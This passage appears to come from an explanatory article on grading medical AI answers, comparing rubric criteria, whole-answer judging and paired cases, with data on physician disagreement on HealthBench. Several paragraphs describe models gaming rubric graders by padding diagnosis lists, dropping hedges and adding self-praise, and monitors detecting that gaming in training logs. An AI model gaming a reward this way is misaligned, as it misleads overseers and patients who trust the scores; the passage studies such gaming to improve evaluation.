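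Extra diagnoses and missing hedges weren't among the planted features. Models should discover and exploit both easily, because they already write long lists and unhedged claims. A useful next experiment would plant a bonus for each cause stated without a "may" or "could", and record whether gaming starts sooner than with a bonus for breadth or for flat wording alone. But CHERRL's rubric score itself comes from a language model, so judges without the rubric would also need to check for padding.

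### What doctors disagree about

Replacing the language model with a physician would avoid some of these biases, but physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on HealthBench answers. Each case was one criterion applied to one answer, usually by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every case had exactly two verdicts, even an ideal grader could match only about 89% of the verdicts, because it would have to contradict one physician whenever the two disagreed.

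The obvious explanation would be that medicine is uncertain. In the part of the data with labels for uncertainty, that turned out not to matter:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

This is encouraging for criteria on hedging. Physicians can apparently agree on whether an answer handles a medically unsettled question well, even when they might answer it differently. Among HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, disagreement was also lowest for hedging, at 19.2%, and highest for seeking context, at 30.0%.

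The passenger's message probably belongs in the table's bottom row, because it leaves out age, medical history and whether a calf is swollen. One physician may picture a healthy student and another a patient recovering from surgery, so they could reach different verdicts on the same answer without either being careless. A majority vote wouldn't show which patient the answer was for. It would be better if the grading instructions specified what to assume, or if the rubric rewarded asking about the missing facts.

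However, missing context accounts for only a small part of the problem. The uncertainty labels explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation in the verdicts was specific to the case, and differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of it. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

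Human judgement is therefore a usable standard if it comes from enough people and the results preserve their disagreements. When only two physicians judge a case and they disagree, there is no majority, and recording either verdict as the truth would train a grader on an arbitrary choice. When ten physicians divide evenly on whether B "communicates clearly", half credit is a more accurate target than a yes or a no. Physicians may also agree and still be wrong, for example because they share a habit of tolerating long lists.

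### Criteria, whole answers and pairs of cases

Grading criterion by criterion is the easiest method to check, because a doctor can look up the sentence that earned each point. Besides making the errors already described, this method also misses anything the rubric doesn't mention and faults in the answer as a whole, such as how hard it is to notice the clot in B's list.

A grader that judges the whole answer without a rubric can detect the concealment. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did so when it preferred the untrained model's shorter answers. Among HealthBench questions where both methods gave a clear result, the panel chose the same winner with and without the rubric 58.5% of the time, about twice the rate on the main set of medical questions. But a whole-answer grader may not check the right facts, and it has its own biases, as with the paper reviewers that favoured confident prose in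 their overall ratings.

Wang and colleagues' results show that whole-answer grading can miss gaming. Their model trained on instruction-following with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, possibly because the judge also rewarded self-praise.

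Graders can expose a habit that looks harmless in any one answer by comparing answers to paired cases that differ in one finding and checking whether the list changes. Comparison also helped Wang and colleagues look for the start of gaming in training logs. An agent that compared early answers with late ones detected it in all six runs, while monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three.

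Comparing pairs can miss padding too. A model could put strain first when a sore spot reproduces the pain and embolism first when it doesn't, yet still pad both answers with lupus and asbestosis. Noise can also hide a real difference. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed identical papers repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, while the confident and hedged versions differed by 0.2 on average. Detecting an effect that small takes many pairs or many repeated reviews.

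| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each criterion separately | Missing facts, advice or warnings | Faults no criterion covers, and poor emphasis |
| Whole answer, no rubric | Padding, muddle and poor emphasis | Facts the grader doesn't check, and flaws it happens to like |
| Paired cases | Lists and verdicts that ignore the evidence | Faults that both answers share |

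A pair of messages can also test the grader. The grader scores answer A twice, once with the original message and once with the message in which pressing a sore spot reproduces the pain. A's statement that "the likeliest cause is a blood clot" fits only the original, because strain is the most likely cause in the other. A should therefore pass the criterion "names the most likely cause for this patient" with the original message and fail it with the other. A grader that passes A both times is checking that the answer fits the topic without considering the patient's details.
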